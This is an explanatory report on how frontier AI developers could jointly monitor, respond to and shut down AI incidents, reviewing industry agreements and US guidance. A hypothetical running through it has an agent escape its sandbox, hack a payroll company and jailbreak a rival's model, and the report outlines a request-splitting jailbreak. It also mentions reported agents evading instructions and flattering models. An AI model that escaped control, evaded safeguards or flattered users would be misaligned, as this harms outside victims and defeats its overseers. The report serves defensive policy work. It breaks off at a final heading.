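# Institutions for joint incident response and monitoring among frontier AI developers

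## What a shared institution for AI incidents would do

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They compete, and each has its own security staff. A shared institution is a body that several of them fund or join and that acts on their behalf. The idea gained urgency in 2026, when developers disclosed a series of incidents in which AI agents (systems that use a model to act towards a goal with little supervision) appeared to evade human instructions and in some cases hacked outside websites. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) lists the main incidents.

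In September 2026, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. A standards body writes rules, and a separate question is whether it should also be able to respond while an agent is running uncontrolled on someone's servers. A hypothetical incident helps show what that response would involve.

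### One incident, three developers

Suppose developer A is testing an agent on a simulated company network. The agent finds a gap in the test environment and escapes onto the internet, though nobody told it to. It breaks into the servers of a payroll company that has nothing to do with AI. To get further, it opens an account on a model that developer B sells as an online service and uses that model to write attack code. B's model would normally refuse, but the agent has found wording that gets past its safeguards. The same wording works on developer C's models.

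At this point no one has all the information. A has odd outbound traffic in its logs, and B has a new customer making strange requests. The payroll company has an intruder and does not know whose it is, and C has a flaw in its safeguards that it does not know about.

Information sharing is the continuing, usually voluntary exchange of findings about threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities. It would have helped most before the incident began. If B's own testers had found the wording a month earlier and passed it on, B and C could both have fixed their models, and the agent would have needed another route. Once the incident is under way, sharing can still get a warning to C, but it doesn't help get the agent out of the payroll company.

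Joint monitoring means pooling signals from several developers to detect what none would detect alone. Unusual traffic at one developer could be a badly configured test, and a suspicious customer at another could be a security researcher. If both cases involve the same internet addresses at the same minutes, they look much more like one agent working in two places. Information sharing can consist of a monthly call, but joint monitoring requires a person or software to compare the data continuously.

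Incident response means containing an incident as it unfolds, limiting its harm and recovering from it. Here A has to stop the agent, B has to close the account and the payroll company has to lock the intruder out, preferably in an order that preserves the logs and leaves the agent no way back in. A shared institution could provide someone who knows whom to call at all four organisations and who decides that order.

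Coordinated shutdown is a drastic measure in which several developers stop a model, a service or a training run together, under terms agreed beforehand. Most incidents would not call for it. This one might, if A stopped its agent and then found a copy still running on rented servers, using B's model for part of its thinking. B could cut off the service, but the copy could move to C's, where the same wording works. Both B and C would have to stop their services to close that route, and even then the copy could turn to a model that anyone can download and run, which no developer can switch off. B and C would be turning away paying customers over an incident that neither of them caused, which is a good reason to settle in advance who decides and what trigger (a condition fixed beforehand) sets off a joint action.

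A promise by each developer to be able to stop its own models falls well short of this. Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed such a promise on 9 November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. On joint action, the signatories only recognised the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. In the example, the declaration would oblige A to have a working off switch for its agent, and B and C to have one each for their services, but it would not oblige any of them to coordinate a shutdown.

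### Why reporting is something else

Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority of an event that meets set criteria. Australia's government announced plans for a duty of this kind in November 2026. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that frontier developers operating in the country would have to notify the government of incidents rapidly, though the announcement leaves the thresholds open. If A's agent had broken into an Australian payroll company, such a law might oblige A to tell the government, but telling the government would not remove the agent from the servers.

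This sounds too obvious to need saying, but people in the field do run the terms together. The complaint comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief of May 2026. The Forum is an industry association whose member firms (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have had a voluntary agreement to share safety information since March 2025. Its brief sorts the three activities along four dimensions:

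| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set window | In real time, after someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight of safety and security | Containment and remediation |
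| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

The practical reason to keep sharing, reporting and response in separate columns is that each fails in its own way. Sharing depends on trust, and according to the Forum it quickly loses its value once participants fear that what they pass on will bring a penalty or a lawsuit, or help a competitor. Reporting depends on the threshold for what counts as an incident. If the definition is too broad, the authority receives so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find, and if it is vague, each company applies it differently. Response depends on preparation, and a company that has never rehearsed will be slow however well it shares and reports.

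The form of words that B's testers might have found a month early would probably fall below any sensible reporting threshold because it had harmed nobody, yet C needs to hear about it. The Frontier Model Forum would have companies share findings like this, and most near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), voluntarily. It also warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to a legal duty to report. In slides of the same title for a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, the Forum describes itself as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

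The comparison does not cover joint monitoring or coordinated shutdown. Joint monitoring would be continuous, like information sharing, but its purpose would be detection. Every developer would send data to a common pool and receive alerts from it. Coordinated shutdown would happen within minutes or hours of a trigger. It would require people with the power to switch off a commercial product, who are unlikely to be the people on the information-sharing calls. A body that does the Forum's kind of sharing well would therefore still have to develop most of what either function requires.

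### When one security team is enough

Some incidents do not need a shared institution. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. The people in charge of the run were the ones who could end it, and calling a rival company would not obviously have helped them do so sooner.

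A developer can handle an incident alone only if everything that has to be seen or switched off belongs to it. In the example, A's team can terminate the agent in its own test environment, but it cannot read B's customer records, close B's account, patch C's models or clean the payroll company's servers. It may not even know that B and C are involved.

Under the Forum's brief, "the affected developer's" technical, legal and security teams primarily lead incident response. That works for the September case, but in the example it is hard to say which developer is the affected one, because A's agent did the damage, B's service helped, and C has the unpatched flaw. The brief's examples of outside parties who may assist are lawyers, forensic consultants and security contractors, and in serious cases government agencies or "sector-specific bodies". They do not include other developers, although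 a shared institution could perhaps count as a sector-specific body.

US government guidance is similar. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents. It is primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and it covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The eighth practice is coordination with affected parties. In an opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The payroll company would have reason to agree, because it needs to find out whose agent it is dealing with. The guidance helps mainly if A first discovers that the agent is its own,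 or if the payroll company happens to call A, since one practice is for developers to set up channels for reports from outsiders.

The same document contains the most careful definition of what has gone wrong at A. A control incident is a significant action by an AI agent that breaches the limits on the agent and that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. (The agencies write "super intelligence control incident", because the US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in official documents.) A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, whereas a control incident originates from an AI system, so one event can be both. A control incident can also involve no hacking, for instance if an agent makes a payment that nobody authorised.

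In the example, A has a control incident and the payroll company has a cybersecurity incident. B arguably has only a misused account, because a hostile party manipulated its model into writing attack code, and the agencies count actions that result from hostile prompts as instructed. C has had no incident of any kind. A shared institution that waited for members to report their own control incidents would therefore hear only from A, and only after A had noticed the incident.

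### Lean design and standing response capacity

A lean design for a shared institution has a small secretariat that hosts calls, keeps contact lists and drafts standards, but no standing response capacity. In the example, the secretariat could put A, B and C on a call together, and would then depend on whatever staff the companies chose to lend. That might be enough, since most of the expertise is in the companies anyway, but the response might take two days.

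Standing response capacity means having staff, authority, money, access rights and procedures in place before an incident. The staff are on call at all hours and can interpret an AI agent's logs. They have the authority to ask a member company to suspend an account and get an answer without a week of legal review, or to declare that the trigger for a joint shutdown has occurred. They also have a standing right to see certain data at each member company, under rules that protect customers and trade secrets. The procedures include severity scores, call lists and drills. The three US agencies also recommend scoring and drills, but for a single organisation's own use.

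A shared institution would also need funding. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* traces the three companies' plan to a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wrote that funding "would need to be substantial" and come mostly from industry. He was referring to the talent and computing power needed to test models before release. A response team would be a further expense, and it would be hard to justify because it would have little to show in a year with few incidents.

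The Forum's advice on capacity covers only part of what a shared institution would need. The Forum distinguishes being able to receive reports from being able to act on them, and it advises institutions to invest in designated personnel, clear protocols and internal coordination, in proportion to the incidents they expect. That covers staff and procedures, and money by implication. The Forum hardly mentions authority and access, perhaps because a company responding to its own incident already has both. A shared institution would have to get them from its members, who are rivals and would be reluctant to grant them. Hiring a good team would be easier than getting that team the access it needs.

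### Build it all, or begin small

The central dispute is over how many functions a shared institution should start with. Some argue that it needs all four, with standing capacity for each, because nobody can recruit a team and negotiate its powers in the middle of a crisis. Others argue that it should start with sharing or standards and add functions as its members come to trust it and learn what they need.

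The Frontier Model Forum's brief partly supports each side. It urges the field to get the architecture right from the outset, arguing that norms and institutions will be difficult to revise once a major incident forces decisions under pressure. It also says that organisations with playbooks, tested escalation procedures and existing outside contacts respond better than those that build these things under pressure. This is plausible, but the brief offers no cases to show it. The Forum's own sharing scheme, however, is deliberately narrow. It covers three categories of information, and the Forum thinks this narrowness makes the exchange useful and keeps companies taking part. The Forum is also cautious about expanding the scheme. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* sets out a plan to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and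 to add further channels as needed.

These positions are partly compatible, because an institution can be designed in full but start with one function. The two sides differ mostly in their guesses about when the first incident that no single developer can contain will happen. If it is years away, a body that begins by sharing information can add the other functions in time, but if it is months away, the body will have to respond with whatever it had at the start. Starting small also has a political advantage. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, CNA reports, and a body that could switch off several companies' services together would be more open to that charge than one that only shared information.

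The evidence on this dispute varies widely in quality. Agreements and announced plans are good evidence of what companies will publicly commit to, but not of whether they would act against their own interests. Design studies set out who should do what in a joint response, but they don't show whether the arrangement would work in practice. The case reports from 2026 concern real agents and real victims, but they depend heavily on what developers chose to disclose. Other fields have faced real crises with and without shared response teams, but their emergencies may differ from AI incidents in important ways. For example, an AI model might work around attempts to stop it, which a bank run cannot do. Tests of joint monitoring measure detection only under the conditions the testers chose. Models of coordinated shutdown are only as reliable as their assumptions about what each company gains by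 refusing to take part, and legal precedents come largely from industries that did not have to stop an AI model.

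## Agreements and plans among frontier developers

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share information is the only joint arrangement among frontier developers that has run long enough to have a track record. The White House accord dates from September 2026, and the federal process for disclosing incidents dates from October. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up is still a plan. Whether any of these would protect against an escaped agent depends on what it obliges companies to do.

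### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

When the Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023, its mandate included establishing secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. Its member firms signed the sharing agreement in March 2025, about 20 months later. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent roughly the last year of that time working with the members' experts and lawyers to define the scope and put legal protections in place. That is slow for companies that had all agreed on the goal. A second agreement should be quicker because the legal groundwork now exists, but rivals would probably struggle to negotiate emergency powers over each other in the middle of a crisis, given how long this agreement took.

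The agreement covers three categories of information. Members can share vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (ways of wording a request that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from). They can share threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate their models, including who may be behind an attack and what technical traces it leaves. They can also share "capabilities of concern", such as signs that a model could operate autonomously, carry out cyberattacks or help someone build a biological weapon.

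These categories only partly cover the example of the escaped agent. The agent's manipulation of B's model qualifies as a threat. A's side is harder to classify, because an agent that has attacked a payroll company does not threaten a frontier model until it targets B's, and A may not know that it has. A's lawyers could probably treat the escape as dangerous autonomy, but they would have to work that out while the agent was still running.

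The agreement also limits how recipients may use shared information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all aimed at safety or security. A company may improve its safeguards, monitoring and threat detection. It may also look for the reported weakness in its own systems, build tests, do safety research, write internal policies and train its models to close known safety gaps. The remaining use is incident response, which the Forum defines as strengthening response plans by "identifying threat-specific procedures and countermeasures in advance". Members can use shared information to prepare for incidents separately, but the list includes no joint action.

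In its public descriptions of the agreement, the Forum mentions no duty to share a finding, no deadline for sharing one and no duty to fix anything.

### One jailbreak, from finder to recipients

Suppose B's testers find a new class of jailbreak that splits a forbidden request into several harmless-looking ones, none of which the model would refuse. It keeps working when they try it on different topics, so the flaw is general and doesn't depend on a particular wording.

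B now has to decide whether to tell anyone. The finding belongs in the vulnerabilities category, but B might prefer to fix its own model first, or might not want to admit the flaw to rivals. If it shares the finding, it can send working examples along with a description. The Forum provides the legal and technical channel, which keeps the exchange confidential, protects B's intellectual property and keeps the companies within antitrust law.

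Safety researchers at A and C, assuming both are members, then try the examples on their own models. Some examples fail at once because the models differ, so the researchers have to adapt the method before they know whether they have a problem. If there is one, they can add the examples to their tests, train the model to recognise the pattern and monitor for it. They are not allowed to use B's finding to improve their products in unrelated ways.

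After that, they decide how to respond. C might patch its model within a day or delay the patch until after a product launch, and B might never find out which it did.

The Forum has confirmed only parts of this route, and the rest is inferred from its rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has supported their efforts to make their models safer. Before the agreement, the Forum had already helped notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic had covered in its publications.

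### What the Forum has not published

The February update also says that the Frontier Model Forum used shared information to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests about biology or cybersecurity that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May the Forum called the first year's results promising and credited the scheme with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

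These claims come from the organisation that runs the scheme, which gives no figures or worked examples to support them. Outsiders do not know how many findings the members have exchanged, how long a finding takes to reach the other companies, or who acts on it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared developers in late 2025 and called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear". The February update established little beyond the fact that members use the agreement.

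Some secrecy is reasonable because attackers could use a list of flaws, but publishing an annual count and the typical time from finding to fix would reveal little. For incident response, speed matters most. If a warning takes three weeks to reach another developer, the scheme can help with prevention but not with a live incident. If it takes an hour, the Forum already has one part of a joint response, a trusted channel between the right people, whether or not it meant to build one.

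Individual companies report some incident response capacity of their own. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has response leads, on-call rotas and the ability to roll back a model worldwide, which it had used after an update made its GPT-4o model too flattering. Z.ai, a Chinese developer outside the Forum, reported a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and at least one live drill in the previous year. These are the companies' own survey answers. If they are accurate, a shared institution could build on existing teams, but it would have to connect them, since as far as outsiders can tell they have no agreed procedure for contacting each other.

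### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's four founders, all except Microsoft, are planning a second body. The idea dates from 14 July 2026, when Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

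In Hassabis's version, developers would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the US. The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier. It would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

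Almost all of this happens before release, but the essay briefly mentions two further roles for the body. Developers would work with it on "critical post-release vulnerabilities", and it could coordinate a slowdown in development if necessary. The work on vulnerabilities might grow into incident response, although fixing a flaw in a released model is a different job from tracking down an agent. A development slowdown falls well short of coordinated shutdown, because it would not stop an agent already running on a current model.

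In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the body to answer to the US government and be operating before the end of the year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had similar ideas. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), all three favoured a body that could certify compliance and limit access to systems it judged too dangerous.

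By September the government had dropped out of the plan. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies' hope of federal oversight faded when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Information broke the story, and the most detailed free account of its report is a Chinese-language summary, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the federal plan. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more. The three companies tentatively call their planned organization the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

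李 lists four functions for the authority: supporting outside testing of models before deployment, writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specifying how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises, and accrediting independent auditors. The working group was still debating whether the authority should also test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of that testing, though some in the group doubt it has the resources to keep up.

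None of these functions is operational response. The rules on incident reports come closest, since they would set what A has to report and perhaps how soon, but they would not make anyone responsible for reading A's report at any hour and calling B. The reported list omits both the post-release work and the coordinated slowdown in Hassabis's essay. The list is secondhand and the companies were still discussing it, so either idea may have remained under discussion without The Information's sources mentioning it.

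### Enforcement, staff and members

The comparison with FINRA makes the plan sound stronger than it is. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that a supervised self-regulator depends on mandatory membership, industry funding and a government agency that can direct or veto its actions, and that its rules bind members with the force of law. The planned authority would presumably have the funding, but without a statute, a company that disliked a ruling could resign.

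Stan reports that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the authority would have. This gap predates the September plan. In July, when federal supervision still looked likely, Thomas called enforcement the least developed part of the proposals because they did not explain who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer broke or contested a ruling.

In Thomas's own design, the body's staff would audit developers, most disputes would end in a settlement, and the body could order extra tests or stricter monitoring. The supervising agency would handle the worst violations, including those that warranted suspending a released model. A developer could appeal an adjudicated decision to the body's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court. This process seems sensible for dealing with a developer that skimps on testing, but it is far too slow for responding to an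 escaped agent, and Thomas does not propose an emergency procedure. The easiest part of his design to adapt would be a standing committee of safety officers from every developer, which could report new risks directly to the board.

He also estimates that a good AI engineer would cost roughly $1 million a year. Keeping one seat on a response desk filled around the clock takes at least five people, so each seat would cost about $5 million a year at that rate. The companies could afford several such seats if they agreed that it was worth paying engineers to be on standby.

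Independence from government also limits what developers can do. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, lists capabilities of the federal government that no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing environments and the ability to coordinate with international partners. A team tracking an agent across rented servers in several countries would want at least the international coordination.

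The membership rules are still undecided. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models will probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Starting without these developers is defensible for a standards body, but it would seriously weaken an incident response body, because an agent that lost access to the members' services could move to a non-member's model.

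As of early December 2026, the only sign that the authority had launched was an unconfirmed claim by a news aggregator in October. The companies had not yet missed their own target, but Hassabis's original hope of a working body by the end of the year looked doubtful.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company is to run internal controls on its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

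In the first layer, each company promises to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Taken literally, this means the incident at A will never happen. It is hard to see how any developer could guarantee that, and the accord does not specify what A owes anyone if it breaks the promise.

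All four layers operate inside a single company. A would have to monitor its own agent but would have no obligations to B, C or the payroll company. The only joint commitment is to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two auditors could therefore grade the same kind of failure differently.

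The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed some dates, which CNA reports:

| Date | Milestone for each company |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place, including controls on unexpected access to outside systems |
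| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Four weeks is a short time to hire an auditor, especially over Christmas, but hiring one is a concrete step, and outsiders will be able to ask whether it has happened. There is no stated penalty for missing a deadline. A report by the news site Semafor, carried in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding", while Trump called it "morally binding".

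There may still be a legal way to enforce the commitments. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomes the commitments, notes that publishing them could let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against a company that breaks them. The threat of FTC action might push companies to hire auditors, but it would do little during an incident, when one developer must decide whether to suspend an account based on another's report. Cato also complains that nobody has defined who decides whether controls are "robust", what sanctions the government may use, or what happens when a new developer declines to sign.

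Earlier voluntary commitments have a mixed record. In July 2023 a group of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic promised the Biden administration, among other things, to make progress towards sharing information. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that when 16 signatories were asked in late 2024 whether they would keep the promises under a new president, only some committed to doing so, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Yet both companies signed the Forum's sharing agreement a few months later. Companies may keep such a promise after the government that asked for it has gone, probably because sharing takes little effort and is useful to them. It is less clear that they would keep a promise to shut down a profitable service.

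### The federal process for disclosing incidents

In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. It began dealing with incidents almost immediately, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on live systems during testing.

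Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later, the Force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The next day, NIST and its partner agencies published their voluntary incident practices, which also include a channel for near misses.

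It remains to be seen how binding that "must" is, since the practices are voluntary and the accord created no new regulatory requirements. The meaning of "immediately" is also unclear. Hoefer recounts that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, that Anthropic detected this in late September and that the police learned of it in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, but most of it had passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to disclose. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay much more than a duty to report immediately, which would have saved perhaps a week or two.

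Michael's process, as announced, is one-way incident reporting from developers to federal officials. If A reported its escaped agent, someone would then have to decide whether to warn B and C. It is not yet public who would decide or how quickly they would act. None of the dates agreed on 3 December concerns this process.

A duty to report incidents could also interfere with the sharing that already works. Hoefer says the Force's interest extends to jailbreaks, which Forum members send each other. If a jailbreak that B's testers found in the laboratory counted as a reportable incident, B would have a reason to keep quiet about it, a danger the Forum warned of in May. Hoefer also worries that a candid account of what failed and when the company knew is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. Michael could avoid much of this by limiting the duty to events outside a test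 environment, but he would then lose some early warnings.

### Cartels and self-policing

Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who made the cartel accusation, objects to who drafts the safety rules, who has a say in them and whom they protect, but not to safety rules as such, according to a September blog post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

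Hassabis had offered a partial answer two months earlier. Under his proposal, any organisation could qualify as a frontier lab by building a model that met the benchmarks, smaller developers' models would be exempt, and the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. But somebody would still have to choose the benchmarks. Thomas, who supports the FINRA model, concedes that incumbents would have an interest in drawing the boundary to suit themselves, and would therefore give that decision to the government supervisor. The September plan has no supervisor, which makes Gomez's complaint stronger than it would have been in July.

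The complaint is weaker when applied to incident response. Companies can use standards and certificates to keep a competitor out of the market, but leaving that competitor off an emergency call list hurts them, because an agent could move to the competitor's service. A shared institution could therefore open its response arrangements to every developer, including Cohere, while the argument over who writes the standards continues.

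Other critics doubt that companies can police themselves. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, Stan reports. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution, without necessarily solving the problem. This is a fair point, since the three companies behind the new authority already belong to the Forum.

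The developers partly agree. All three companies wanted federal oversight and turned to a private body after that effort stalled. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has continued to ask the government for formal standards and a regulator, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Zuckerberg, by contrast, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products. His position is consistent with his signing the accord, which asks each company to take that responsibility, but it makes Meta unlikely to be an early member of any body with power over its services.

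### Where the four functions stand

In the table below, "present" means that a function operates now, and "planned" means that its sponsors have announced it or reportedly intend it. "Absent" means that public descriptions do not include the function, and "unknown" means that they do not make clear whether it is included. The table has a column on incident reporting for comparison, because much of the new planning concerns it.

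| Arrangement | Information sharing | Joint monitoring | Incident response | Coordinated shutdown | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Present | Unknown: members can share threat indicators, but perhaps nobody compares them continuously | Absent: members may use shared findings to prepare their own plans | Absent | Absent |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Unknown: Hassabis proposed a coordinated slowdown, which the reported plan omits | Planned: rules for developers' reports |
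| White House accord | Unknown: companies will meet, but to set standards and best practices | Absent: each company monitors its own models | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Federal disclosure process | Unknown: officials might pass warnings on to other developers | Absent | Absent: developers remedy harm themselves | Absent | Planned |

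## Design studies of a joint response

A joint response by frontier developers has only been described in documents, most of which cover just part of it. The largest part is a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes the set as the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models. The agencies wrote for one organisation with its own agent and staff, so applying their advice to developers A, B and C and the payroll company takes some guesswork, mostly about who may do what on another organisation's systems.

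### What the agencies ask of one developer

The practices build on NIST's general advice on cybersecurity incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) revised that advice for the first time since 2012. That advice suits agents poorly. According to a NIST workshop abstract (2026), Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, thinks every phase of the traditional response cycle needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent.

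Preparation is the most demanding stage for a developer. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises it, a developer should expect that its agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". It should give each agent only the access its task requires, run it on single-use machines, and route its traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed destinations. It should take special care over two escape channels, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and running the model where nobody is monitoring it. A training run or test should begin only after senior leaders have accepted the remaining risk.

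If A did all of this well, its agent would probably never leave the sandbox, so a joint response is for cases where A did most of it and the agent still got out.

### The first hours

A's best chance of noticing the escape is to watch four layers: the model, the harness (the software that runs the model and gives it tools), the machine underneath and the network. The agencies also want developers to check that their monitors work, and they suggest canaries, decoys such as a fake password that no legitimate task would touch. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects attackers' AI tools to run into decoys because the tools currently favour speed over stealth. A's agent might be more careful, but decoys take little effort to set up and could work across companies. If A gave B and C a list of its fake passwords, either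 of them could recognise A's agent as soon as it tried one on their systems.

Parnes points out that the four layers leave out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. He co-founded a security company, so he has an interest in the matter, but he is plainly right about a joint response. B cannot see A's model, harness, machines or network. It has only a customer account and its own records of that account, which are also useful as evidence because A's agent played no part in writing them.

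Once someone has noticed the incident, the agencies want the developer to notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. That covers the payroll company and B, but it is much less clear that it covers C, which the agent has not touched yet. C might hear about the shared flaw only when A circulates lessons learned, and the agent could have moved there by then. A joint procedure would have to add a duty to warn the developer the agent could move to next.

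Contracts can also restrict notice. B may have promised its customers that it won't share their details with a competitor, and A may have promised its testing partners confidentiality. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at the May workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. Lawyers can draft such terms before an incident, but if they are first asked to approve disclosure while an agent is inside a payroll system, they will mostly refuse.

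Triage means deciding how serious the incident is and who leads. If A, B and C each score severity on their own scale, A's "moderate" could be B's "critical". A shared institution would need one scale and a rule for choosing the lead. The simplest rule would be that the agent's developer leads, and that the institution's duty officer leads until that developer is identified. The top of the scale also needs a definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. One agent in one payroll system probably falls short of that definition, but an agent that is copying itself between rented servers might meet it.

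The first message should include only what people have observed. A will be under pressure to settle quickly on a reassuring explanation, such as a badly configured test. If B receives that explanation before the logs, it may stop investigating.

A joint response differs most from three separate ones in containment. For a single developer, the agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents, revoking any credentials the agent obtained, rebuilding compromised environments and removing any back doors the agent left. Participants at the NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use many tools and connected services. They wanted containment to cut off the agent's permissions wherever it is running. Three organisations now control those permissions. If B closes the account first, the agent may switch to C before A has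 found its process, and if the payroll company resets its passwords first, the agent may use an undiscovered back door. The safest order is probably to copy the logs, then agree on a minute for everyone to act at the same time.

Responders can also make the opposite mistake of stopping too much. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations may suspend entire systems if they can't establish how far an AI incident extends. Its response framework therefore adds two tests to the usual ones: whether people can observe what an AI system is doing, and whether they can contain it. B should be able to suspend one account without cutting off every customer, but only if A can give it enough detail to find the right account.

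Somebody at each company also needs the authority to act. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA, in an alert of 30 November about attackers using AI agents, told organisations to designate people authorised to contain an attack. Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. He was talking about a company deciding about its own system. Three rival companies, each with its own legal department, would hardly decide faster unless they had made most of the decision beforehand.

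### Evidence, restart and publication

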